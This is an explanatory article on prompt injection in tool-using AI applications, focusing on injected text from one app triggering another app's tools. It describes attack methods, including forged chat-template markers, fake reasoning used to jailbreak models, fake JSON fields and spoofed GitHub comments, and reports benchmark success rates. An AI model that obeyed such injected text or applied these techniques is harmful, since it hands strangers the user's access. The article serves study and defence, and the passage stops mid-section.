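# Prompt injection through cross-assistant invocation: how injected text redirects an AI application

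## How does an AI application decide what to run next?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker puts instructions into text that the model will read, and the model acts on them as though they came from someone entitled to give them. When these applications could only produce text, the usual damage was a bad answer. Many now also let the model take actions, such as searching a mailbox, creating a calendar event, switching on a light or handing part of a job to another AI system. Injected text can then change which program runs, and text that enters through one app can trigger a different one. "Cross-assistant invocation" is a label for this last pattern, where an assistant is any app or agent that a user or another model can call on, either by name or because a task requires it.

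The attack needs no exotic machinery. It uses the same loop that handles harmless requests, so a harmless request is the place to start.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a user has connected an AI application to her email and calendar. She has a flight confirmation in her inbox, and she types, "What is on my calendar today, and add the flight." This is an ordinary request, similar to two sample prompts in Google's help pages for the Gemini app. One is a question about today's calendar, and the other has Gemini find a friend's email about a weekend trip and add the trip to the calendar.

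The model only reads and writes text, so it cannot open a calendar itself. The application first assembles a context, which is all the text the model reads before producing its next output. At this point the context contains the developer's instructions, the user's sentence and a description of each available tool. A tool is a piece of functionality, such as "list events" or "send email", that the application offers to the model. Its description gives a name, a few words on when to use it, and a schema for its arguments. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, these descriptions go into the system message in a syntax the model was trained on.

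Applications label each part of the context with a role, such as "system", that shows what kind of party it comes from, and the roles are ranked. *Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026), a security analysis of the apps that run inside ChatGPT, describes three levels there: system messages, which the model is trained to obey above everything else, then user messages, then tool output. Other companies arrange roles differently. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* explains that the interface to its Claude models has no separate role for tools and puts the result of a call in a special type of block inside a user message. In both designs, the labels are in the same context as the text they label, and attackers can sometimes forge them.

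After reading all this, the model emits a tool call before it answers. A tool call is structured output that names a function and its arguments, such as "list events" with today's date. Nothing has happened to the calendar yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own."

The dispatcher, which is ordinary program code, runs the call. A short sample in OpenAI's guide checks the function name in the call. If the name matches the weather function, the code fetches the weather for the supplied coordinates; if it matches the email function, the code sends the supplied text to the supplied address; otherwise, it raises an error. The call contains a name and arguments but no record of where it originated, so a dispatcher of this kind cannot distinguish a call prompted by the user's request from one prompted by a stranger's email. OpenAI also offers a strict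 mode, which guarantees that arguments fit the schema, but it doesn't block an attacker's email address because that address is also valid under the schema.

The dispatcher gets back three appointments as text. The application adds the call and its result to everything that was in the context before, and sends the whole lot to the model again. Now the model has the appointments but no flight, so it emits a second call, a search of the mailbox. Back comes the text of the confirmation email. On the third reading the model emits "create event", with the date and departure time that it found in the email. On the fourth it has nothing left to call and writes its reply to the user, which ends the loop. One sentence from her has produced three tool calls, and for two of them she never specified the arguments. (A model may also emit the calendar lookup and the mailbox search together, which saves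 a round.)

In Anthropic's version, the loop is a "while" loop in the application's code. As long as the model's response stops for the reason "tool use", the application runs the tools and repeats the loop. For some tools, including web search, the loop runs on Anthropic's servers, and several searches may take place before the application receives any response.

An agent is a language model that works in such a loop until a task is done. Larger applications have several agents, perhaps one for the calendar and another for smart-home devices. Above them is an orchestrator, the model that receives the user's request and decides which agents or tools to run. Another agent can look much like a tool to the orchestrator, because it has a name and a description, takes arguments, and returns text.

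The tools don't have to come from the company that built the application. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. A developer runs a server that offers tools. The application, which MCP calls the host, requests the server's list of tools and later sends it the model's calls. ChatGPT's third-party apps work this way. MCP describes its tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them automatically based on the context. The MCP specification, which had a new version on July 28, 2026, recommends that a person should always be able to deny a call and that applications should validate results before the model reads them. The specification uses "should" for both recommendations and "must" for binding requirements.

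MCP's design principles also keep servers apart. No server can read the whole conversation or inspect another server, and anything passed between servers goes through the host. This isolates the servers as programs but does little to isolate their text, because results from every server used in a conversation end up in one context. Wang and colleagues describe ChatGPT's version of this context as a flat store, shared by the user and every connected app, with no provenance (a record of which party each piece of text came from).

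### Naming an app, or leaving it to the model

The user in the example didn't name an app, although "calendar" comes close. Wang and colleagues use "explicit invocation" for cases where the user types an app's name or picks it from a menu, and "contextual invocation" for cases where the model determines from the conversation that an app is relevant and calls it unasked. Gemini supports both. A user can type @ and select an app, and Google says that Gemini otherwise uses an available one automatically.

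ChatGPT has moved towards choosing apps from conversational context. In *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI listed two triggers for a connected app, an @-mention and the tools menu, and said it was experimenting with conversational context as a third. Wang and colleagues, who took their snapshot of the app directory in May 2026, found that the model could call a connected app that the user had never added to the chat. OpenAI's current help page, *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, tells users to describe what they want done and offers the @-mention as an option.

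When nobody has named an app, the model considers several things listed in OpenAI's *User interaction*, an undated guide for app developers: the chat history (including earlier tool results and memories), brand names in the request or in search results, the names and descriptions of tools, and whether the user has already linked the app. Much of this is text that neither the user nor OpenAI wrote. The guide encourages developers to write descriptions that say when to call a tool, such as "Use this when the user wants to view their kanban board", rather than generic copy. This is legitimate, and without it the model would choose badly among similar apps, but it means that a third party's wording is meant to influence which app runs.

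An explicit @-mention selects an app for the current request, but once that app's result is in the context, the model chooses the next call based on everything it has read. The basic loop doesn't restrict later calls to the app the user named, so an application must enforce any such restriction separately. Earlier messages can also determine which service is used, as in a harmless example from Google's help page. A user first asks for a summary of recent emails from an elementary school, then asks when pajama day is. The second message doesn't name a service, but the model can infer it from the conversation history.

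An AI application can also start running with no user present. ChatGPT users on some plans can set up tasks that start when a new Gmail message arrives, someone posts in a Slack channel, or there is activity on a GitHub pull request. The task then follows an instruction written days or weeks earlier, and the message that triggers it may come from anyone who knows the user's email address. App permissions still apply, and the task pauses if an action requires the user's approval. How often it pauses depends on a setting that ranges from "always ask" to, for eligible apps, "allow all actions", which OpenAI describes as carrying elevated risk.

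### The choice as a function

Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVisor*, a paper that proposes a defence against prompt injection, write the agent's choice at step *t* as a function of four arguments:

$$T_t = \mathcal{A}(I_{\text{sys}},\ I_u,\ H_{t-1},\ C_t)$$

Here $I_{\text{sys}}$ is the system instructions, $I_u$ is the user's request, $H_{t-1}$ is the history of earlier calls and their results, and $C_t$ is content retrieved from outside, such as an email or a web page. The output $T_t$ is either a pair $(f, \mathbf{args})$, where $f$ is one of the available functions $\mathcal{F}$, or $\emptyset$, meaning no call. The notation simplifies slightly, because language models usually sample their output, so the same four inputs can lead to different calls on different runs.

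Each argument matters to the result, which is easy to check on the calendar request by changing one and holding the other three still.

| Argument | In the calendar request | Who can write in it | A change that alters the next call |
|---|---|---|---|
| $I_{\text{sys}}$ | Developer's instructions, tool descriptions | The developer; makers of connected tools | A rule against creating events unasked: the model puts a question to the user instead |
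| $I_u$ | The typed sentence | The user | No "add the flight": no mailbox search |
| $H_{t-1}$ | Calls so far, appointments found | The model; every tool that has returned something | The flight is already among the appointments: no new event |
| $C_t$ | The confirmation email | The airline, or anyone who can send her email | A later departure: a different time in the arguments |

The last row shows why the problem is hard. The agent has to respond to the email to copy the departure time, so making $\mathcal{A}$ ignore $C_t$ would stop the attack but also break the feature. The user presumably wants the email to supply only a time and a flight number, and her request to determine the choice of $f$. But $\mathcal{A}$ does not separate these roles, so anything in $C_t$ can affect both the choice of $f$ and the arguments. $\mathcal{F}$ also contains every tool available at that moment, whether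 or not it relates to flights. Google lists calendars and smart-home devices among Gemini's possible connections, so an application connected to both can control the lights while it reads an invitation, and researchers have used calendar entries to attack Gemini in this way.

The arguments are also less separate than they look in the notation. Ying and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot change $I_{\text{sys}}$. That is reasonable for the developer's own words, but less so for tool descriptions. OpenAI says these go into the system message, and under MCP they come from whoever runs the server. (MCP does require applications to distrust a tool's annotations, the optional notes on how it behaves, unless they come from a trusted server.) Retrieved content can also move from one argument to another. An email that is $C_t$ at one step can be part of the history at the next, and can then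 affect every later call in the conversation, even after the user has changed the subject.

### Injection and the confused deputy

With the function in hand the two basic kinds of prompt injection are short to define. Ying and colleagues consider an attacker who cannot alter the model, the system instructions or the tools, and can only add text to the inputs. Writing $\oplus$ for that addition and $\delta$ for the attacker's text:

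$$\text{direct: } I_u^{\text{adv}} = I_u \oplus \delta_{\text{dir}} \qquad\qquad \text{indirect: } C_t^{\text{adv}} = C_t \oplus \delta_{\text{ind}}$$

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person using the application and types the instruction, typically to get around the developer's rules. In indirect prompt injection, the user makes a benign request, and the instruction is in content the model reads to answer it. The user is then the victim and may never see the injected text.

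A successful injection can change the tool $f$ in the output, as when the user asks for a summary and the agent forwards the document to someone. It can also leave $f$ unchanged and alter only the arguments. For example, the user asks the agent to send a message, and the agent calls the email tool as expected but sends the message to a recipient the attacker chose. A check on tool names alone would catch only the first kind of change.

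Injected text can change the call, but it often fails to. Ying and colleagues ran injections against an undefended agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks. Six of the seven injection styles they tried each succeeded in 2 to 4 percent of cases, while the seventh succeeded in 45 percent. The average across styles is not very informative, since an attacker can use whichever one works.

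An application redirected this way is what security engineers have long called a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. The sender of an email has no access to the recipient's calendar, files or lights, but the application does, because the user granted it. If the email changes $T_t$, its sender gets the use of that access without holding it. No password leaks, and no component malfunctions in the usual sense. The dispatcher receives a well-formed call, and the calendar service receives a request from an application that the user authorised. Wang and colleagues describe the language model in ChatGPT as the deputy, since it decides which tools to call, with what arguments, and what to do with the results.

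Cross-assistant invocation is the case in which the injected text reaches the model through one assistant and the resulting $f$ belongs to another. The term is descriptive and not an established one. The literature has several names for attacks of this family, which overlap a good deal and mostly reflect the product or the older attack that their inventors had in mind:

- Cross-plugin request forgery dates from ChatGPT's plugins, the predecessors of its apps, and alludes to cross-site request forgery, in which one website causes a visitor's browser to send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in.
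- Automatic agent invocation means that content read by one agent of a product causes the orchestrator to start a different agent of the same product.
- Control-flow hijacking comes from the exploitation of ordinary software, where an attacker diverts the order in which a program executes its instructions; in a system of several agents, the attacker diverts the order in which the agents run.
- Cross-app context poisoning is Wang and colleagues' name for an injection that one ChatGPT app leaves in the shared conversation and that takes effect through another app, which the user invokes later.

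## How does this attack differ from a jailbreak?

A jailbreak tries to make a model produce what its safety training tells it to refuse. For example, someone might ask for a napalm recipe in the form of a bedtime story. Many people call this prompt injection too, and both attacks do use crafted text to make a model do what it shouldn't. Simon Willison (2024), a software developer, objected to this usage in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. He defines a jailbreak as an attack on the safety filters inside a model, and prompt injection as an attack on an application built on a model. By his test, an attack is prompt injection only if the application joins trusted text, such as the developer's prompt, to untrusted text.

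Direct injection passes this test but still resembles a jailbreak, because the attacker is the user. It differs from a jailbreak because it targets a rule that the developer of one application wrote.

| | Jailbreak | Direct injection | Indirect injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | The user | The user | Anyone whose text the model will read |
| Who suffers | The model's maker, through bad publicity; at worst, victims of a crime the model helped with | The developer or operator of the application | Usually the user |
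| Boundary crossed | The model's safety training | The developer's instructions | The line between content to read and orders to follow |
| What counts as success | The model produces something it should refuse | The application breaks its developer's rule | The application does something the user never asked for |
| Where a defence can sit | In the model's training, and in filters on requests and answers | Mainly in code that checks what this user may do | Mainly in code that limits what can happen after the model reads outside text |

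The two attacks also differ in the harm they can do. According to Willison, the most common harm from a jailbreak is an embarrassing screenshot, and in 2024 he knew of no real crime that a jailbroken model had made possible. The harm from an injection depends on what the application can do. An attacker who injects text into a translation app might make it talk like a pirate, but the same trick could make an assistant with mailbox access send the attacker the user's password-reset emails.

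### Why refusal training gives little protection

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes attacks, reported to Google in February 2025, that used text in calendar invitations, emails and shared documents to make Gemini switch on a boiler and open a window in an apartment. Nobody would train a model to refuse to switch on a boiler, book a hotel or delete a calendar event, because the user may well ask for these things. The actions are acceptable in themselves and are wrong here only because an attacker ordered them.

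A little notation shows why this defeats refusal training. Let $a$ be the act that some text asks for and $s$ the party who wrote the text. Training a model to refuse harmful requests teaches it something close to a function of the act alone, $r(a)$: refuse the napalm recipe, whoever wants it. A defence against injection has to satisfy

$$r(\text{boiler on},\ \text{owner}) = \text{comply}, \qquad r(\text{boiler on},\ \text{stranger}) = \text{refuse},$$

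and no function of $a$ alone can return both answers. The model would need to know $s$ as well, and without provenance it has to infer $s$ from labels and wording. Some researchers call a wrong inference of this kind role confusion.

Filters trained on jailbreaks have the same weakness. Willison's example is a product sold as a "prompt injection" detector that blocks the bedtime story about napalm but passes a plain request to find the latest sales figures and forward them to an outside address. A sales manager might type the same request for legitimate reasons. Here it is an attack because it arrived in an email from a stranger, which a filter can't detect if it checks only the wording.

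Refusal training still helps when the injected order asks for something the model would refuse to do for anyone, such as writing abusive text. But the attacker usually chooses the order, and can choose one that looks harmless.

*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack in which even the result looks unobjectionable. An agent helped a user choose among three options, and the attacker controlled only some text attached to one of them. The text contained no false facts and gave the agent no new permissions, and the option always met the user's core requirements. The text directed the agent to keep that option in focus, connect it to what the agent knew about the user, and offer help with the next steps. With GPT-5 as the agent, this text raised the option's acceptance rate by an average of 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in three simulated environments,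 compared with neutral text. Six different language models played the users, so the figures are weak evidence of how often people would accept the option. The experiment also did not vary the agent's safety training, so it can't measure how much that training contributes. It does show an attack that gives refusal training hardly anything to catch, because recommending a suitable product is the agent's job.

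Developers can also train a model specifically to ignore injected orders, which is a different exercise from teaching it to refuse harmful ones.

### Where the term came from

Prompt injection was discovered before it was named. The AI security company Preamble says in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* that it privately reported the flaw to OpenAI on May 3, 2022. Ten days later, a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, asked whether services that wrap GPT-3 were vulnerable to an equivalent of SQL injection, "like, a prompt-injection attack?" Willison (2025) credits this tweet with the term, although people usually credit him. The tweet came four months before his own post.

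*Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) appeared on September 12, 2022, a day after Riley Goodside published experiments with GPT-3. Goodside's prompt told the model to translate a text into French. The text contained an order to disregard the prompt and output a taunt, and the model did so. The attack still worked after he added a long warning to the prompt that the text might contain tricks. Willison argued that this was a security hole, because companies were already building products by joining a fixed prompt to whatever a user typed. On September 15, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that replied to any mention of remote work, and users soon got it to threaten to overthrow the president.

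In all these cases the attacker typed directly into the application, and any harm fell on the operator. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described a much more serious threat in *Not what you've signed up for*, and introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for it. They pointed out that earlier work had assumed a malicious user, and studied what happens when the instructions come from somewhere else. One of their targets was Bing Chat, which ran in a browser sidebar and could read the page the user had open. Text on that page could steer the chatbot even if the text was invisible to the user. They also found that retrieved text could control whether and how an application called other programs, which is the basis of cross-assistant invocation.

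The same paper also uses "prompt injection" for attacks by users who want to get around content restrictions, so the two meanings were already mixed in 2023, and they still are. Willison complained that a taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute, files jailbreaking under direct prompt injection. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* finds the same grouping in two references that security teams often use, the OWASP list of top risks for language-model applications and MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI. Pillar, a vendor in this market, grants that the grouping has some logic, since both attacks manipulate a model through crafted input. In Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking*, Sander Schulhoff says that an online discussion involving Goodside, Willison and Greshake changed his mind about the distinction. In 2024, Willison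 doubted that the usage could still be corrected.

The broad definition is valid, but it makes published results hard to compare. A success rate for "prompt injection" may measure how often users talked a chatbot into swearing or how often strangers' emails triggered tool calls, so readers have to check who the attacker was.

### Attacks that are both

Some attacks belong in both categories. Suppose a shop's chatbot has a discount tool that only staff may use, and a customer types text that imitates an instruction from the shop. If the model then calls the tool, the customer has carried out a direct injection. As in a jailbreak, the user is trying to get something the system should deny them. But a discount isn't dangerous content, so there is no reason for refusal training to cover it. Nassi and colleagues mention a chatbot forced into giving discounts as an example of direct injection.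 The dispatcher can block this attack with an ordinary check of whether the customer's account is allowed to use the tool, regardless of the model's output. The same check fails against indirect injection, because there the account belongs to the victim, who does have permission.

The categories also overlap when a developer puts safety rules in the prompt. When ChatGPT gained the image generator DALL-E 3, many of the restrictions on what it could draw were instructions in the system prompt. A user who overrides such an instruction has used prompt injection to jailbreak the model.

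An attacker may also use jailbreak techniques to get a model to obey an injected order, even one that looks harmless. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* notes that developers put safeguards against injection in their system prompts and that attackers can bypass many of them by jailbreaking the model. Willison thinks the attacks described in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a 2023 paper on jailbreaks, can also break defences against injection, especially those that use AI to detect it. Better resistance to jailbreaks can therefore make some injections harder, but it doesn't help against injections that need no jailbreak.

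### How far the SQL comparison holds

The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to query a database. A poorly written website builds its query by pasting whatever the visitor typed as a username between two quotation marks. If the visitor types a quotation mark followed by a command, the quoted part ends early and the database runs the command, which might delete a table. The standard fix is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the database a query with a placeholder and supplies the username separately, so nothing in the username can change the command.

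Prompt injection has the same cause as SQL injection. In both attacks, a program joins trusted instructions to untrusted text and passes the result to something that acts on instructions. The comparison suggests keeping the two separate, and in his first post Willison hoped for an interface to GPT-3 with one parameter for the instructions and another for the data. A reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already had separate "instruction" and "input" parameters, and that injections in the input still worked. Goodside proposed putting the user's text in quotation marks, as a database driver would, but someone soon found a way around that too. By April 2023 Willison had added a note calling parameterised prompts "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the current architecture of language models.

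A quotation mark in SQL is part of a formal grammar, which the database applies in the same way every time. *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (Willison, 2022) quotes the security engineer @glyph, who observed that SQL injection is a syntax error, so correcting the syntax corrects the error. A prompt has no formal syntax to correct, and to a language model a quotation mark is one more piece of text that makes some continuations more likely than others.

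David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the fullest version of this argument in a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He writes that a model has no separate handling for data and instructions, because "there is only ever 'next token'", where a token is the small unit of text that a model predicts. In his example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate has hidden an instruction in a CV to approve the application. The developer thinks of the CV as data, but the model processes it in the same way as the recruiter's instruction. Training a model to give priority to instructions, or marking the data for it, therefore imposes a distinction on a technology that doesn't have one.

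Models do treat text differently according to its label, because developers train them to, and David C accepts that such methods make attacks harder. But training doesn't give the guarantee that a parameterised query gives for every possible username. It works for most inputs, and an attacker can keep rewording until one gets through. Willison adds that a prompt which holds up on one model may fail on the next version, so the developer has to start testing again. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. This is a judgement about how current models work, and he offers no proof. His argument also concerns only the model, and the code around it can still give guarantees.

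He would rather treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but they have to assume this one will sometimes obey the wrong party, so they need to limit the consequences. He advises them to consider the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the application's tools. He also passes on a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level.

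A drawback of the rule is that once the model in the flight example had read the airline's email, it could no longer write to the calendar, so it couldn't add the flight.

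## Why can ordinary text act as a control keyword?

A control keyword is any marker in the text that an AI application uses to decide what to run and whose words it is handling. It can be a role label, the punctuation around a sender's name, data formatted like a tool call, or an @-mention like those in some attacks on Gemini. Anyone can type these markers, and their effect depends on what reads them. A parser, a program that reads input by the rules of a formal grammar, either recognises a marker or treats it as plain characters. A language model has only learned from examples what markers look like and what tends to follow them, so even a poor imitation can work on it.

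### Markers the model has learned

After its first round of training, a language model can only continue text. *Inside the Prompt* (Yeung, 2026), an explainer for the security company HiddenLayer, shows Meta's Llama 3.1 8B continuing "Hello!" with whatever seems likely to come next. Developers turn such a model into an assistant by training it further on conversations in a fixed format called a chat template. Special markers in the template show where each message starts and ends and which role it belongs to.

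A tokenizer converts all text into numbers, one per token, before it reaches the model. The markers have numbers outside the range for ordinary text. In a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, they might start at 128,001. A well-built application encodes the messages first and adds the marker numbers afterwards, so if a user types out a marker, the tokenizer splits it into ordinary tokens. In Yeung's example from GPT-4o, the opening of a system message takes three tokens when the application inserts it and 13 when someone types it.

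A stranger's text can't produce the genuine numbers, which makes this resemble a parameterised query, but models often follow the typed version anyway. Yeung's explanation is that the scraps lie close to the genuine marker in the model's internal representation, and one of them, the word "system", is the same token in both versions. Text behind a fake marker may not get the full authority of a system message, but it gets more than plain text would. HiddenLayer's researchers used this against Gemini in Google Workspace. They copied the markers for the end of one text and the beginning of another from Google's openly published Gemma models, put them into an email, and could then make the assistant show the user whatever they wanted.

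Chang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *ChatInject*, measured how much forged markers add to an attack's success rate. They placed an attacker's order in a tool's output, once as plain text with an attention-grabbing opening and once with the same words inside the target model's own system and user markers. They ran both versions on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, a benchmark of injections that steal data or do direct harm. On AgentDojo, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out every step of the order. The table gives success rates in percent for six models whose templates are public.

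| Model | InjecAgent, plain | InjecAgent, forged markers | AgentDojo, plain | AgentDojo, forged markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 8.5 | 39.4 | 17.5 | 54.8 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 0.0 | 14.2 | 0.3 | 51.4 |
| Llama-4 | 50.1 | 79.4 | 1.0 | 17.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0 | 57.3 | 0.3 | 20.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 5.9 | 29.3 |
| Grok-2 | 16.5 | 17.7 | 6.1 | 19.3 |
| Average | 15.1 | 45.9 | 5.2 | 32.1 |

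The most striking case is GLM-4.5, which never followed the plain injected instruction on InjecAgent but followed the marked one more than half the time. Grok-2's behavior hardly changed on that benchmark. Chang and colleagues suggest this is because its template has only light separators between roles, which gives an attacker less to imitate.

Markers also let an attacker fake a whole conversation. Someone who injects text normally gets one attempt and can't reply if the model refuses. Chang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write seven-turn dialogues in which a "user" explains why the action is needed and an "assistant" agrees to it, and put each turn inside the matching markers. This raised the average attack success rate on InjecAgent to 52.3 percent. Persuasion accounted for part of the effect. On AgentDojo, Qwen-3 followed 60.9 percent of the injected instructions when the same kind of dialogue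 was in plain text, and 80.5 percent when it had markers.

An ordinary parsing bug may explain some of these successes. Chang and colleagues reached the models through outside providers, whose servers may have encoded the typed markers as genuine ones. But the bug can't explain all of the successes, because they also tried each model with other models' markers, which belong to a different vocabulary. GPT-oss's markers raised the success rate on Qwen-3 from 17.5 to 36.0 percent on AgentDojo. Other models' markers didn't always work, however. GLM-4.5 followed 57.2 percent of InjecAgent's injected instructions when they used its own markers and at most 0.3 percent when they used another model's, so strange-looking text is not enough by itself.

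An imitation marker has to be close to the real one in the model's internal representation, whether or not the two look alike to a person. Chang and colleagues rewrote the markers with lookalike characters from other alphabets, which the tokenizer encodes quite differently. The success rate on Qwen-3 fell to 17.5 percent, the same as for the plain attack. GPT-oss also fell to its plain-attack rate, and Llama-4 nearly did. Similarity in the internal representation also predicted fairly well which model's markers would work on which other model.

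Chang and colleagues looked for a possible mechanism in attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. They compared the weight on the user's instruction with the weight on the attacker's. Adding the markers raised the attacker's share from 48.6 to 67.9 percent in GPT-oss and from 47.4 to 54.5 percent in Qwen-3. This fits the idea that markers confer authority, but observing the shift in two models doesn't establish that it causes them to obey the attacker.

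Keeping a template secret offers limited protection. GPT-4o's template is proprietary, but markers from GPT-oss, a model from the same company, raised the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 6.4 to 40.1 percent on AgentDojo. On the same benchmark, markers from Google's open Gemma-3 raised the rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro only from 8.2 to 10.3 percent. All these models are now old by the field's standards, and the rates are weak evidence about their successors.

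### Text that sounds like a role

A marker is only one of the cues a model can use to infer a role. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that wording is a stronger cue. In their account, injected instructions succeed because they sound like something a user would write, even when they are labeled as tool output.

In their main experiment, Ye and colleagues imitated the role in which a reasoning model writes its chain of thought before answering. No outsider should be able to write in this role, and training leads models to act on the conclusions they reach there. The researchers had another language model write fake reasoning in the target's style, in which the target seemed to decide to comply. They hid this in a web page with an order to upload a file of secrets, then told an agent with command-line access to summarise the page. The order alone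 succeeded in 0 to 2 percent of 100 attempts on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded in 26 percent. With the fake reasoning added, it succeeded in 56 to 70 percent of attempts on every model.

The same trick works as a jailbreak. Six OpenAI models complied with at most 4 percent of 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark when the requests were unmodified or used standard jailbreaks. After Ye and colleagues added fake reasoning, three of the models complied with more than 80 percent, and the other three, all in the GPT-5 family, complied with 17 to 52 percent.

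Ye and colleagues varied the jailbreak's fake reasoning in two ways. When they replaced plausible justifications with absurd ones, such as the colour of the user's shirt, the success rate fell only from 63 to 60 percent. When they kept the argument but had a language model rephrase it without the phrasing typical of the target's reasoning, the rate fell from 61 to 10 percent. Success therefore depended far more on the style of the text than on the quality of its argument, which is hard to explain if the models were evaluating the text as a claim from outside.

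To see how models represent roles internally, Ye and colleagues trained probes. A probe is a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations $h_t$ at token $t$ and estimates which role the token belongs to. One of its outputs is

$$\text{Userness}(t) = P(\text{user} \mid h_t),$$

and there are matching scores for tool output, reasoning and the other roles. The training material was ordinary web text, with every passage wrapped in each of the five roles' tags in turn. The passages were identical across the roles, so the probe could learn only the effect of the tags.

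The probes still responded to style when the tags were wrong or missing. Ye and colleagues took the user messages from 200 real conversations and put them inside tool tags, roughly where an injected instruction would appear. In four open models, this text scored 76 to 88 percent on Userness and never more than 20 percent on the score for tool output. In a shorter test on one model, reasoning-style text scored 85 percent as reasoning with the correct tags, 83 percent with no tags and 85 percent inside user tags.

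They then tested whether the Userness score predicts an attack's success. They wrote 212 wrappers for one fixed order to send out a file, varying the formatting and the role that the wrapper claimed for the order. Some wrappers simply stated in plain English that the text came from the user. These made up all of the top 5 percent by Userness, although only 24 percent of the wrappers claimed the user role. Over 1,000 attempts, the order succeeded 2 percent of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70 percent in the group with the highest. Because the wording of the order never changed, what it asked for can't explain the gap.

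The results support the claim that style outweighs the tag when the two conflict. Ye and colleagues go further and conclude that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", meaning in the model's internal representations. That seems too strong, because the probes did learn to tell tags apart on neutral text, so the models must represent the tags in some way. Role confusion also can't fully explain which attacks succeed, since the plain order almost always failed on most models despite being phrased like a user's command. Ye and colleagues attribute this to training on familiar attacks, which they say leads the model to recognise a request to upload secrets as suspicious, whoever makes it. This is plausible and would explain why rewording so often makes a failed attack work, but they infer it from the pattern of results and don't test it separately. The probes also cover only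 four models, of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the evidence for the GPT-5 models is only behavioural.

### Structure the model has to guess

Text can also mislead a model without posing as anyone's order. When a tool returns an email, it usually returns a structured record with fields for the sender, the subject and the body. Quotation marks, colons and braces show where each field ends. The email service fills in the sender, and the stranger writes the body. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, call data of the first kind trusted ($D_T$) and the second untrusted ($D_U$). The attacker can add text $D_A$ only to $D_U$. With $I$ for the instructions and $\Vert$ for the addition, they describe a successful injected order as

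$$\mathrm{LLM}\big(I, (D_T,\ D_U \Vert D_A)\big) \approx \mathrm{LLM}\big(I \Vert D_A,\ (D_T, D_U)\big)$$

and a successful data injection as

$$\mathrm{LLM}\big(I, (D_T,\ D_U \Vert D_A)\big) \approx \mathrm{LLM}\big(I, (D_T \Vert D_A,\ D_U)\big).$$

The left side is the same in both because the attacker writes in the email body each time. The model's output differs. In one case, it is close to what the model would have produced if the attacker's text had been part of the instructions, and in the other, to what it would have produced if the text had been part of the trusted data.

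A stranger can send an email whose body contains text that looks like the end of that email and the start of another from a colleague's address. The email tool correctly escapes each quotation mark in the body, putting a backslash before it to show that it is content, so any parser that reads the record will find one email. A language model may still answer as though there were two, because it has only a learned tendency to treat escaped quotation marks as content, not a rule that they can never end a field.

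Choi and colleagues tested this with simple reading questions, such as who wrote the first comment or how many events a calendar holds. Their 157 cases covered emails, calendars, shared files, GitHub pages, paper reviews and web pages. They tested GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. On records in JSON, a common format for structured data, the models returned the attacker's version in 31 to 43 percent of attacks, depending on the model. On summaries of web pages, they did so in 33 to 100 percent of attacks, with both OpenAI models at 100 percent.

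Exact punctuation made little difference in JSON. With GPT-5.2, attacks using several substitutes for the quotation marks and braces succeeded 36 to 43 percent of the time, and replacing a quotation mark with a dollar sign worked nearly as well as the escaped original. The overall structure mattered more, with success across the six models falling to between 12 and 20 percent when the fake fields didn't form a complete record. Exact punctuation did matter on web pages, where attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded every time with the real brackets and 20 to 53 percent of the time with inexact ones. Attackers can use the real brackets there because web agents don't escape them.

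### Three attacks on products

Choi and colleagues then built attacks on agents that people use, starting with agents that operate a web browser. Such an agent gives the model a summary of the page in which every button has a reference number, and the model chooses what to click by number. A product review can imitate an entry in this summary, describing a harmless "Read More" button but giving it the number of the real "Buy Now" button. When a user asks for a summary of the reviews, the model tries to open the rest of one, and the agent buys the product instead. The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser, which all numbered elements in order, so the attacker could predict the number. It failed on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which gave each element a random identifier.

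The second attack targets coding agents. A developer asks the agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer recommended in a GitHub discussion. Specifying the maintainer's fix is a sensible precaution, since anyone can comment there, and the agents did refuse a command from an unknown user. But a stranger can post a comment containing text that looks like a separate comment under a maintainer's name, and the agent then proposes the stranger's command as the maintainer's fix.

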